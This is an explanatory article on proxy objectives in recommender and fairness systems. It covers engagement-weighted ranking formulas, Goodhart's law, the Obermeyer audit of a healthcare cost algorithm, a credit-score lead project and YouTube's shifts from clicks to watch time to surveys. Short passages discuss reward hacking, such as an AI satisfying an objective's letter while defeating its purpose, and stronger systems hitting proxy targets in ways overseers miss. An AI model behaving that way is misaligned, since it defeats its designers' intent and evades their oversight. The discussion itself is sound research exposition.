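# Proxy objectives in recommender systems and algorithmic fairness, and why their failures were called injustice rather than misalignment

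## What a proxy objective is and who studies its failures

A proxy objective is a recorded quantity that a computer system predicts or maximizes in place of the goal it should serve. Police departments want to know about crime, but they have records of arrests. A video site wants to show people videos they will be glad they watched, but it has logs of how long they watched. Hospitals want to find the patients who most need extra care, but they have those patients' bills. The best-known audit in this field examined this last substitution. Proxies of this kind now help decide who gets a job interview, where police patrol and what several billion people see when they open their phones.

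### Training on a label

Engineers build most predictive systems by supervised learning. They gather past cases, each with some recorded facts and one recorded outcome, and make that outcome the target variable, or label. Training then adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce a cost function J(θ), which measures how far the predictions fall from the labels. The engineers then test the model on cases kept out of training. Both steps compare predictions only with the label, so a model whose label is arrest predicts arrest, even if everyone who works with it calls its output crime risk.

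Someone has to choose the label a model predicts, and the right choice is seldom obvious. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, give the example of an employer who wants personable sales staff. The employer has sales figures but no data on who is personable, so the hiring problem becomes one of predicting sales figures. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, describe work by Mullainathan and Obermeyer, who looked for the entries in a medical record that best predict a stroke. Accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies were among the strongest predictors, though none of them makes sense as a risk factor. The data held billing codes for stroke, which a patient acquires by having insurance, getting time off work, seeing a doctor and receiving the right tests. The model had therefore largely picked out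 people who use a lot of health care.

If the error in a label differs systematically between groups, the label has what researchers call label bias, and an accurate prediction of the label is a biased prediction of the true outcome. Suppose police arrest half of offenders in the north of a city and a fifth of those in the south, and never arrest an innocent person. A model correctly gives one resident of each district a 10 percent chance of arrest. The northerner's chance of having offended is then 20 percent, and the southerner's is 50 percent. The model is calibrated with respect to arrest (people with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their group), but not with respect to crime. Testing would not reveal the problem because, as Passi and Barocas point out, the test cases get their labels from the same process as the training cases.

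### Ranking by predicted actions

A recommender system, the software that orders the posts in a feed or the videos on a home page, adds a step. Its models estimate the probability that this user will take each of several actions on this item: click, like, reply, share, keep watching. The collective name for such recorded behavior is engagement. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the products and sorts the items by the total:

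score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Outsiders know this formula best from Twitter, now X, which published its version in 2023. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, give some of the weights as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet, and 0.5 for a like. A second release in January 2026 kept the weighted sum, and the weights X published that August lowered the reply weight to 5.0. Li and Gao also distinguish the formula's probabilities from its weights. The probabilities are forecasts, which can be right or wrong. More training data can't correct the weights, because they are the platform's judgment of what each reaction is worth.

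X's released code shows the form of its ranking objective but leaves out much of the content, so people outside the company can check only part of it. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the ranking code for a feed that starts from some 1,700 candidate posts and found 13 places where the code depends on models, services, lists or settings that the release does not contain.

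Here is an invented feed of three items. The platform weights a click at 1 and a reply at 5. The last column shows how the user rated the item out of 10 a day later.

| Item | Chance of click | Chance of reply | Score | User's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip headline about an actor | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Friend's post about moving house | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 6 |
| Article on the new local bus timetable | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9 |

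The gossip ranks first and draws the most clicks, but the user values it least, and the score doesn't include the user's rating. The probabilities in the table may all be accurate, in which case a better model wouldn't change the order. Changing the weights helps a little. With a reply weighted at 15, the friend's post overtakes the gossip, 0.95 to 0.90. But the bus article has the lowest chance of both actions, so it stays last with any positive weights.

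Real formulas are less crude than this one. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes that Twitter also gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback, such as a user marking a post as uninteresting. Still, real feeds show a similar gap. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that researchers surveyed 715 X users about their values and found that posts at odds with those values were more likely to reach the "For You" feed.

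People can engage with a post without valuing it. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) gives the examples of replying to a post because it made them angry, clicking to find out what a vague headline refers to, and watching out of temptation. The paper borrows the idea of construct validity from the social sciences, which is how well a measurement captures the concept it is used to measure. It treats "value" as an unobserved variable and ties it to Twitter's "See less often" button, assuming that nobody values a post they press it on. In the resulting model, a retweet was stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply was stronger evidence than a click. Twitter's 2023 formula instead put replies above retweets, giving one reply as much weight as 13.5 retweets. This difference doesn't show that the formula was wrong, because the model defines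 value through the button, and a platform may want replies for other reasons.

Replacing one proxy with another tends to change the fault rather than remove it. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate until 2012, which led to many misleading thumbnails, and then switched to expected watch time. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer cited by Thomas and Uminsky, argues that watch time then rewarded conspiracy theories, because viewers who distrust all other media stay on YouTube. Edelson (2025), in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, describes a milder effect: people cut intense sessions short, so platforms that maximize viewing time tend to favor low-intensity content. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and Chaslot's is one insider's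 interpretation, but both attribute what viewers see to the choice of target.

### Misspecification and Goodhart's law

Misspecification is a gap between the objective a system has and what its designers, its users or society want from it, and those parties can want different things. Passi and Barocas describe "financial-aid leveraging", in which US universities predict how large a discount would persuade each applicant to enroll. A school can gain $240,000 over four years by splitting a $20,000 scholarship for one needy student into four smaller ones for wealthier students, who pay the rest of their tuition. The finance office would see nothing misspecified here. Anyone who objects is objecting to the goal itself, and a more faithful proxy for that goal would make the outcome worse in their view.

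Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the usual name for what happens when people optimize a proxy. In the early 1970s, central banks looked for monetary measures with a stable relationship to inflation and made them targets, and in most countries the relationship broke down. The popular wording of the law is Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Thomas and Uminsky add that training a model means making a measure the target, so the law inherently applies to machine learning.

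The law covers several mechanisms. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in alignment research, takes over a list of four from Manheim and Garrabrant:

- Regressional: the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so the top-scoring items owe part of their score to error and disappoint whoever picked them.
- Extremal: hard optimization leaves the range of cases in which the correlation held.
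- Causal: proxy and goal move together without the one producing the other, so raising the proxy does nothing for the goal.
- Adversarial: other people game the measure, as sellers do when they buy fake reviews.

Goodhart's law, as a slogan, is stronger than the mathematics supports. In the simplest model, from *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), the measure is M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error. If the error is normally distributed, only a very weak form of the law holds. If large errors are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), the correlation between M and G turns negative among the highest values of M, and optimizing M further does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) has a separate category for proxies that stay informative however strongly they are optimized. So a proxy need not fail, and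 whether it does depends on properties of its errors that have to be investigated.

Overoptimization occurs when a proxy is a reasonable guide at first, but optimizing it harder makes the true outcome worse. Researchers can measure this when they know the true goal, which in practice means in artificial environments. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains systems that learn by trial and reward on a proxy reward under increasing optimization pressure. It records the true reward at each level of pressure and measures how far that reward falls from its peak to its final value.

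### Who studies this

Fairness research studies discrimination and accountability in automated systems. Its main venue is the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), called FAT* when Passi and Barocas published there in 2019. Researchers in the field ask whose cases a model gets wrong, whether its label measures some groups less accurately than others, who chose that label, and who is accountable for the result. Much of the work draws on disparate impact, a doctrine of US discrimination law under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it burdens a protected group without sufficient justification. The doctrine is directly relevant to the choice of proxy, because an employer may have had another target variable that served the business equally well and burdened the group less.

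Recommender researchers build and evaluate systems that choose items for people, and their main conference is ACM RecSys. Their classic question is how well a system predicts what a user will like or pick. In 2006, Netflix offered a million dollars for the best predictor of its members' ratings. Researchers have since also studied diversity, fairness to creators and users' well-being. Some now describe their work in terms of alignment. In *What are you optimizing for?* (2021), Stray, Vendrov and colleagues define a "recommender alignment problem" and count clickbait among its earliest recognized cases. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tests whether people can tell a feed sorted by a basic human value from their ordinary X feed.

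Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue intended goals, including systems far more capable than today's. Researchers publish it at general machine-learning conferences, in reports from AI companies and on online forums. They ask which objective to give a system, how the system might satisfy the letter of that objective while defeating its purpose, which is called reward hacking, and whether its overseers could tell. A stock example is a reimplementation of the Go program AlphaGo that learned to pass forever. Thomas and Uminsky mention this example but don't pursue it, because reward hacking usually refers to what an algorithm does internally and they want to study systems in which human and algorithmic behavior mix. Their reason partly explains why the two fields have interacted less than their common subject would suggest.

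### Three claims to keep apart

Arguments about proxies tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

1. The harm claim: optimizing proxies has done real harm to people.
2. The objective claim: the cause was the objective, and not only bad data or low accuracy.
3. The capability claim: the same fault becomes more dangerous as systems grow more capable.

An audit or a court record can support the harm claim by showing who lost what. Testing the objective claim requires changing the label or the weights, holding the rest of the system fixed, and seeing whether the harm shrinks. If cleaner records or a more accurate model would have reduced the harm as much, the claim fails for that case. The claim holds by design in the invented feed, where the forecasts are perfect, but real systems have both bad data and bad objectives.

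The capability claim is about systems that mostly do not exist yet, and the case for it relies on theory. *Embedded Agency* provides the central step in that case, arguing that a proxy may show no sign of breaking down under weak optimization, then fail with little or no warning once the optimization is strong enough. If proxies usually fail this way, a good record with today's systems is poor evidence about later ones.

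Someone can fully accept the harm claim and the objective claim and still doubt the capability claim. A feed ranker sorts a few thousand posts that other people wrote. When clicks served YouTube badly, the company noticed and chose another target. Besides a bad objective, the capability claim requires that stronger systems reach high scores in ways nobody wanted, and that people miss this or can't reverse it. The M = G + ξ model doesn't settle the question either, because the answer depends on the tail of the error, which no number of past harms reveals. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) treats an extinction-level version of Goodhart's law as a separate hypothesis from the ordinary one, and notes that none of the Goodhart papers it reviews directly addresses which models would be informative about the extinction-level version.

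## An audit of healthcare costs used as a measure of need

Many US hospitals run care management programs for patients with several serious illnesses. Extra attention from a team of nurses and extra primary care appointments should catch worsening diabetes or heart failure before it becomes an emergency. The programs are expensive, so hospitals use software to help choose who gets in. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used such products. The software ranked patients by how much their care was likely to cost, and at any given rank the Black patients were sicker than the White patients. Like many audits, the paper supports the harm claim, but it also tests the objective claim, which few audits can do.

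Audits of commercial software rarely find the cause of a disparity because companies keep the software's workings secret. Outsiders can document a disparity by comparing outputs for different groups, but without the training data, objective function and prediction method, they have to guess at its cause. Obermeyer's team had the software's inputs, outputs and objective, along with the patients' later medical records. Massive Science's *Is artificial intelligence worsening COVID-19's toll on Black Americans?* reports that a health system that had bought the product let them use the software and data free of charge. According to Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019), they were studying the effects of care programs when routine statistical checks revealed the bias. They took no money from the manufacturer and had no contact with it until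 they had finished the analysis.

Optum, a subsidiary of the insurance group UnitedHealth, made the algorithm. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) names the product as Impact Pro. WIRED reported Optum's claim that the product helped manage the care of more than 70 million people. The often-repeated figure of 200 million Americans a year is an industry estimate for all tools of this type.

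### How the program chose its patients

The study covers primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 were Black and 43,539 White. All were covered by risk-based contracts, which pass some of the financial risk of a patient's care from the insurer to the hospital, so the hospital had its own financial interest in the cost of care. Everyone had insurance, 71.2 percent through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the federal program mainly for people over 65.

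Each year, the software gave every patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrollment. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent the patient's primary care doctor background information and asked the doctor to consider whether the program would help.

The software computed the score from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and itemized costs. It left out race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

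The cost label is two steps away from the program's purpose, which is to help the patients who would benefit most. Finding those patients is a causal problem because it requires estimating how each would fare with and without the program. Health systems avoid this by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. Developers then needed a measure of need, but medical datasets have no variable called "future health needs", as Obermeyer (2024) explained to the US Senate in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, so they used cost. The audit tests whether cost is a good stand-in for need. It assumes that need is a good stand-in for benefit, so it can't show that the sicker patients would have gained more from the program.

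### Calibrated for cost but not for health

The audit's main test is for calibration. With R as the score and Y as the outcome, the software passes if:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

When Y is cost, the software roughly passes. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and care for White patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

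The software fails when Y is health. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the program, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse-controlled diabetes, worse kidney function and more severe anemia. The systolic blood pressure gap was 5.7 mmHg, and the gap in HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points. The paper uses earlier studies to equate these gaps with mortality differences of 7.6 and 30 percent. These percentages indicate how much sicker the Black patients were, but they aren't estimates of deaths caused by the software, because the audit didn't follow what happened to the patients the software passed over.

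The two results fit together because the health system spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Simple averages hide this because Black patients were sicker on average. They cost more than White patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, but also had more active chronic conditions, 1.90 against 1.20. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. When the researchers matched patients on specific illnesses instead, the difference was $1,144. Black patients also had fewer inpatient surgeries and specialist visits, and more emergency care and dialysis.

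Lack of insurance can't explain the gap, since every patient was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers that come with poverty, such as transport, childcare and inflexible jobs, and to how Black patients and the health system interact. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. The audit can't determine how much each cause contributes, but its main conclusion, that cost is a biased label for health in this population, doesn't depend on knowing this.

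The measures of health also come from medical records, so a chronic condition counts only once somebody has diagnosed it. Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.31 a year against 4.94) and more emergency visits (0.35 against 0.19), so doctors probably had fewer routine chances to diagnose them. If so, the count understates how ill Black patients were, and the true gap between Black and White patients at a given score is more than one condition. Lab results depend less on doctors' diagnostic habits, but they exist only for patients who had the test.

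### Training the same model on three labels

These comparisons show a disparity and suggest a cause. To test that cause, the researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest. All three used the same method and left out race, but each predicted a different label: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

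| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

This is close to an ideal test of the claim about the objective, because only the label changed and the Black share of the top group nearly doubled. Cleaner data wouldn't have had this effect, because the cost records weren't wrong. A better cost model might have lowered that share. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the top group under the cost model the researchers retrained on this hospital's patients, compared with 17.7 percent under the original software. That comparison is loose, since the first figure comes from a third of the data and the second from all of it.

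The table also shows a problem unrelated to race, which would have given even a hospital with no interest in racial equity a reason to change the label. The patients picked by the cost model had 10.5 percent of all active chronic conditions, and those picked by the conditions model had 14.8 percent. A hospital that used the cost model to find its sickest patients would have reached 29 percent less of the illness with the same number of places, and some of the sick people it missed would have been White. Obermeyer and colleagues make less of this, calling the three models' performance "notably similar" and stressing how much the racial makeup varies by comparison. A buyer who looked only at the accuracy columns might indeed see little difference between the models.

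Total cost might have been a poor target even for a hospital that wanted only to save money. According to the paper, care management raises spending on primary care and home health aides, and works mainly by preventing the crises that put people in the hospital. The costs a program can save are therefore mostly the avoidable ones. A patient on an expensive, essential drug, for example, has a high total cost that a nurse's phone calls won't lower. The total-cost model found 18.7 percent of avoidable costs, compared with 21.5 percent for the avoidable-cost model.

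The experiment doesn't identify the right label, because each model does best on the outcome it was trained to predict. The ranking of the models therefore depends on which outcome matters most. A count of conditions is also a crude measure of need, since it gives an underactive thyroid the same weight as heart failure.

News reports gave a much larger figure than any in the table. Nature wrote that the Black share of patients selected for extra help would be 46.5 percent if the algorithm were unbiased, and Massive Science rounded this to 47. The number comes from a simulation that starts with the patients the original software placed above the 97th percentile, 17.7 percent of whom were Black. It compares a White patient in this group with a Black patient below the cutoff and gives the place to the Black patient if that patient is sicker, for example with five chronic conditions rather than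 two. The simulation repeats this until the next White patient to lose a place is as sick as the next Black patient to gain one.

No retrained model came near 46.5 percent, for two reasons. The simulation uses the conditions patients actually had that year, while a real model has to forecast them from the previous year's claims and gets many wrong. The simulation also never admits a very sick White patient from below the cutoff or removes a fairly healthy Black patient from above it, which raises the Black share further. The figure is a fair measure of how many sick Black patients the cutoff excluded while healthier White patients got in, but it is far too high as a forecast of what a better label would achieve. The 26.7 percent from the conditions model is a better guide to that.

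### How much the doctors corrected

Optum called the researchers' conclusion "misleading" in a statement to Nature, arguing that hospitals should combine the cost model with other information, above all the doctor's expertise. Doctors helped decide which patients joined the program, so the hospital's enrollment records allow a partial check of this argument.

The people who actually enrolled made up 1.3 percent of the sample, and 19.2 percent of them were Black. The researchers compared this group with several simulated groups of the same size:

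| How patients enter the program | Black share | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrollment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The random draw enrolls patients at the same rate as the hospital did at each score level, but ignores everything else about them. The share of Black patients was 0.9 percentage points higher in the hospital's actual enrollment than in the random draw, a difference that was not statistically significant in the paper's test (P = 0.83). The patients the hospital enrolled were also no sicker than those drawn at random. The hospital could have covered nearly twice as many chronic conditions by choosing the patients with the worst predicted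 health at each score level.

The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, because enrollment also depended on the program's rules about which clinic a patient attended, whether they lived in a nursing home and how long they had kept their insurance. Doctors may also have known things that aren't in the records, such as whether a patient would answer a nurse's call. Still, if clinical judgment was supposed to make up for the gap between cost and need, it did very little here.

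The records can't show how the same doctors would have chosen without any score. Rayid Ghani, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Nature that people should compare an algorithm with human decisions before concluding that it has made matters worse. His team had done so in public health, criminal justice and education, and found the algorithms biased but less so than the people. He hadn't published those analyses, so others couldn't check them. The audit can establish that this software did worse than it would have with another label, but not that patients would have been better off without the software.

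### The manufacturer's replication

The researchers took their finished analysis to Optum, which repeated it on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and got the same result. At equal risk scores, Black patients in that dataset had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. This suggests that the result was not peculiar to the one hospital audited. Optum had good reason to hope for a different answer, so its confirmation is more convincing than one from a laboratory sympathetic to the researchers.

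The researchers and the company then tried to fix the algorithm by replacing the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. They kept the patient sample, the inputs and the training process the same. The excess fell from 48,772 conditions to 7,758, a reduction of 84 percent. Some improvement was to be expected, because the new label included health and the test measured health. The size of the reduction is still informative, because cost remained part of the label.

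The repair needed no new statistical technique, and Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that label biases are fixable. Choosing the new label is harder. Obermeyer told Nature that rerunning an algorithm with another variable is easy as software engineering, and that the difficulty lies in knowing which variable to use when the data come from an unjust society. (The sociologist Ruha Benjamin, who wrote a commentary to accompany the paper, made that society her main subject.)

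Two of the researchers, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), later argued in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* that bias from mismeasured proxies is distinct from the other mechanisms in the literature and harder to detect. The hospital software would have passed most of the checks a careful buyer might run, because it didn't use race, it predicted its label well, and its errors in predicting that label were about the same for both groups. Autor (2025) uses the case as an example of label bias in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, a set of MIT economics lecture slides.

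### Whether the software or the hospital was at fault

Optum responded publicly that its product had worked. UnitedHealth told the Star Tribune that the researchers had confirmed the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." Months later, an Optum spokesperson wrote in an email quoted by Massive Science that the study "grossly mischaracterized" a cost-prediction algorithm based on one health system's incorrect use of it. He also wrote that the algorithm produced no racial bias when customers used it to predict costs.

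Obermeyer agreed that the software predicts cost equally well for Black and White patients, as his own paper reports. But he rejected the idea that one hospital had made a mistake. He wrote that "everyone knew it was a cost predictor", but everyone was using it to predict risk. The evidence mostly supports him. The Society of Actuaries had judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. Nonprofit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies built similar tools. Massive Science lists 3M, Verisk Health and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, among the other makers.

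The dispute affects what counts as misspecification. As a cost predictor, the software had the right objective and met it. The mismatch arose when hospitals used its predictions to decide who needed help, which required no change to the code. An auditor with only the software and its documentation might have found nothing wrong, because finding the fault requires comparing the label with the decision that depends on it. In this case, different organizations were responsible for the label and the decision.

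### What happened to the repair

The 2019 paper describes an ongoing, unpaid collaboration with the manufacturer, which the researchers hoped would put an improved label into a future version of the product. Nobody had publicly confirmed this by February 2024, when Obermeyer testified before the Senate Finance Committee. In the hearing record, *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026), he says that he and the company's technical staff rebuilt the algorithm and made it much less biased, but that it is "not totally clear" whether the company was now selling the new version or the old one. He also told the senators that none of the companies with similar products had publicly disavowed them. In his written testimony, he states more firmly that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today."

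Obermeyer also told the hearing that in 2019 this family of algorithms affected decisions about some 150 million patients a year. The committee's chairman, Ron Wyden, lowered the figure to account for the one repaired product and asked whether 100 million patients were still facing discrimination. Obermeyer replied that he believed cost-predicting algorithms were still in use and had seen no evidence of their withdrawal, but he did not endorse the figure. Wyden then told his colleagues that 100 million was the witness's judgment. No audit supports the 100 million figure. The 150 million is an estimate of how many people such tools scored, and the number who lost a place in a program because of the label must be much smaller, since most patients are far from the cutoff.

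Milliman (2020), an actuarial firm with rival risk models, tested them for racial bias using the audit's definition, under which a model is biased if Black patients are considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Other companies can run this test because it requires only scores and health records.

### Regulators and rules

On October 25, 2019, the day after the paper came out, the heads of New York's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. They told the company to show that Impact Pro wasn't racially discriminatory or to stop using it, the Star Tribune reported. They wrote that reliance on historic spending "appears to effectively codify racial discrimination". Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker also wrote to major insurers. Obermeyer testified that he believed the senators' letters had a great impact, although many of the algorithms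 had stayed in use.

The financial services department later issued general rules for insurers. According to Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*, a company may not use outside data or AI systems until it has assessed whether they discriminate unfairly. If it finds a disproportionate effect on some group, it must look for a less biased alternative. In the hospital case, that search would have led to the label, which used cost to measure need. But these rules cover how insurers accept and price customers, not how hospitals choose patients for care programs.

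Wyden complained at the hearing that the federal health department did not really oversee such systems. He was promoting his Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would require health systems to regularly assess their AI tools for harmful bias. Existing rules dealt mainly with insurers refusing to pay for care. CMS had recently required private Medicare plans to have a medical professional review decisions made with AI. In a memo quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *As AI adoption in healthcare grows, Senate lawmakers weigh regulation, payment approaches*, CMS also told the plans to make sure, before adopting a tool, that it would not perpetuate or worsen existing bias.

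The enrollment figures from Obermeyer's hospital give some reason to doubt that human review is enough. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, gave the senators a starker example of an insurer that used a simpler, non-AI algorithm to deny care. Its human reviewers spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each decision. Mello saw few alternatives to human review, but said the CMS rule didn't specify what a meaningful review would look like.

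Obermeyer proposed requiring developers to say when their products predict cost, and forbidding them to market such products as measures of "risk" or "need", as many did. Independent evaluators would then test the predictions on data the developer had never seen, both overall and for legally protected groups. He wanted Medicare and other public programs to make these conditions of payment. He warned that AI would go on denying care to underserved patients "unless we can re-align AI with our society's goals", a phrase close to the vocabulary of alignment research. He disclosed an interest in the evaluation proposal, having co-founded Dandelion Health, a company that offers such evaluations free of charge with money from foundations.

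He told the senators that evaluators wouldn't need to open the black box. Scores and health records are enough to show that one group has to be sicker than another to get the same help. Tracing that disparity to the algorithm's objective requires knowing what the software predicts. His best-known paper depended on rare access to that information, which the labeling rule would make developers disclose.

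Such tests also require someone to choose which groups to compare. The 2019 audit compared only Black and White patients. Obermeyer expects the same bias against poor and rural patients, and anyone else who gets less care than they need, but the audit didn't measure it. Mark Sendak, who works on health AI at Duke University, told the hearing that almost no empirical studies had tested the algorithms then in use for bias against disabled people.

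## How organizations chose their proxies: fieldwork, company documents and court records

The hospital audit found a faulty label but couldn't show how anyone chose it. Outsiders seldom see that stage, because companies don't publish records of the meetings where staff choose a target. The available evidence comes from fieldwork inside a company, companies' own accounts of their ranking systems, internal documents that a former Facebook employee disclosed, and executives' court testimony.

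### How a good lead became a credit score above 500

Passi and Barocas based their paper on fieldwork with the data science team of a large US e-commerce company, which they call DataVector. One of them worked there as a data scientist from June to November 2017, conducted more than 50 interviews and took over 400 pages of notes. The project they describe belonged to a subsidiary, "CarCorp", which collects the details of people who want to finance a car but have poor credit or little credit history. Car dealers pay for these details, known as leads, and then contact the people.

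CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. His colleagues disagreed about what quality meant. Some judged a lead by the person's salary, and others by whether the dealer had the car the person wanted. They agreed only that a good lead brings the dealer business, and they narrowed this to whether the dealer could finance the person. Dealers have different approval rules, so the task became matching each lead to the dealer most likely to approve it.

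CarCorp processed close to two million leads in 2017 but knew the outcome of few of them, because dealers had little reason to report whom they approved. The data scientists told the business team to start collecting those decisions. Meanwhile, both teams looked for a substitute in their existing data. They had approximate credit scores for about a tenth of the leads, some reported by applicants and some bought from lending agencies, and these scores helped predict who could get financing. Federal law barred the company from getting exact scores without each person's consent. The teams therefore set out to predict scores for the other 90 percent and to treat a high score as the sign of a good lead.

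The scores came as ranges, and different suppliers divided them differently. One might use 476–525 and another 451–500. A data scientist had started to reconcile them when the business analysts offered a shortcut. Market analysis and some word of mouth in the trade suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of approval, so the model would only have to classify people as above or below 500. But too many leads were in the 476–525 range, which includes scores on both sides of 500, and the best accuracy anyone achieved was slightly better than a coin flip. Free tax data by zip code didn't help. The team considered buying data from the credit bureau Experian, but the data scientist couldn't tell whether it would be useful without buying it first. Two months later, the company halted the project.

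By then the target was four substitutions away from the purpose. A credit score stood in for a dealer's decision, the decision for financeability, financeability for quality, and quality for the dealers' continued business. Each step made sense to the people who took it, and the available data determined most of them. Passi and Barocas call the result a "negotiated translation" of the goal. As the target changed, so did the staff's idea of the goal. When a business analyst explained why the project had failed, he talked about how hard it is to tell people with bad credit apart instead of what makes a lead good.

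The two versions of the problem would have treated borrowers differently. Matching would have given nearly everyone some chance of reaching a dealer, but it would have learned from the dealers' past decisions, including any prejudice in them. The 500 cutoff might have sent dealers people they would not otherwise have considered, but it would also have excluded everyone below it, even those whom some dealer would have financed. Passi and Barocas don't say which is fairer, since that depends on whether widening access to loans or correcting dealers' biases matters more. The staff never explicitly debated the ethics of either version.

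The project never produced a working model, so it is not evidence of harm. It is also a single project, which the researchers chose because the work of formulating the problem was unusually visible in it, though they report similar dynamics in others. It is valuable because a researcher was present while the work was being done. An outsider who found a credit cutoff in the finished product might have mistaken it for a lending policy, when the real reason was a shortage of data.

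### YouTube's moves from clicks to watch time to surveys

CarCorp's staff changed their target before they had a product. YouTube changed its target several times while more than a billion people were using the site, and its engineers have publicly explained the changes.

When YouTube started work on recommendations in 2008, its homepage ranked videos by overall popularity. Personalized recommendations then relied on clicks. Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering at YouTube, later gave the example of a tennis fan looking for footage of a Wimbledon match. The fan clicks on one promising thumbnail after another and finds people in their bedrooms talking about the match. Each click counted as a success. On March 15, 2012, the company made watch time the deciding factor instead, and views immediately fell by 20 percent. Goodrow told Business Insider that he swung between pride and panic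 until the analytics showed that as many people were visiting as before and watching for longer.

YouTube gave its reasons on its blog that year. When people watch more, it said, they are presumably happier with what they have found, creators get more engaged audiences, and the site's partners get more chances to earn money. YouTube also compared its audience with television's and concluded that it still needed to grow a lot. The system would now favor videos that lengthened the viewer's session, including time spent on the videos watched afterward. In October, YouTube began applying the same principle to search results.

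Watch time was both a measure of satisfaction and a source of revenue. While satisfaction and revenue were both rising, nobody had to decide which of them the target was for. YouTube then set what it called a "big, hairy, audacious goal" of more than a billion hours of viewing a day by 2016, according to Channels TV's *YouTube Exec Says Goal Was Viewer Value Not Addiction* (2026). That was roughly seven times the 2012 figure of a little over four billion hours a month.

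Some of the engineers came to doubt that viewing time measured how much people valued a video. Jim McFadden, who worked on recommendations, described watching a commencement speech by the novelist David Foster Wallace and realizing that YouTube had no data on how much he had liked it. He worried that too many people considered their nightly hours of sports highlights and makeup tutorials a waste. In January 2017, YouTube began to use a survey of nearly 10 percent of its users that asked whether a video they had watched in the past week was, for example, "one of the best" or "one of the worst". According to a report that Arab News carried late that year, which included interviews with McFadden and Goodrow, viewing time was still YouTube's chief goal, and more viewing lets the company sell more advertising.

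In the later version that YouTube describes, viewers rate videos from one to five stars, and only time spent on videos with four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime". Most people never fill out a survey, so a model predicts their answers, and engineers hold back some real answers to check the predictions. Survey responses have become another label, closer than clicks to what the company says it wants, but a feed that uses them still relies mostly on predicted responses.

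What satisfies users also differs from what society might want. Goodrow conceded in the 2017 interview that people report being satisfied by many kinds of things, and his colleagues accepted that if a user loved a video calling the moon landing a hoax, the system would recommend it more widely. YouTube responded by having human evaluators judge the quality of information in videos and using a model to extend their judgments to the rest of the site. The system then demotes "borderline" videos even if viewers are satisfied with them. YouTube credits this with a 70 percent drop in the time Americans spent watching such videos through recommendations from outside their subscriptions.

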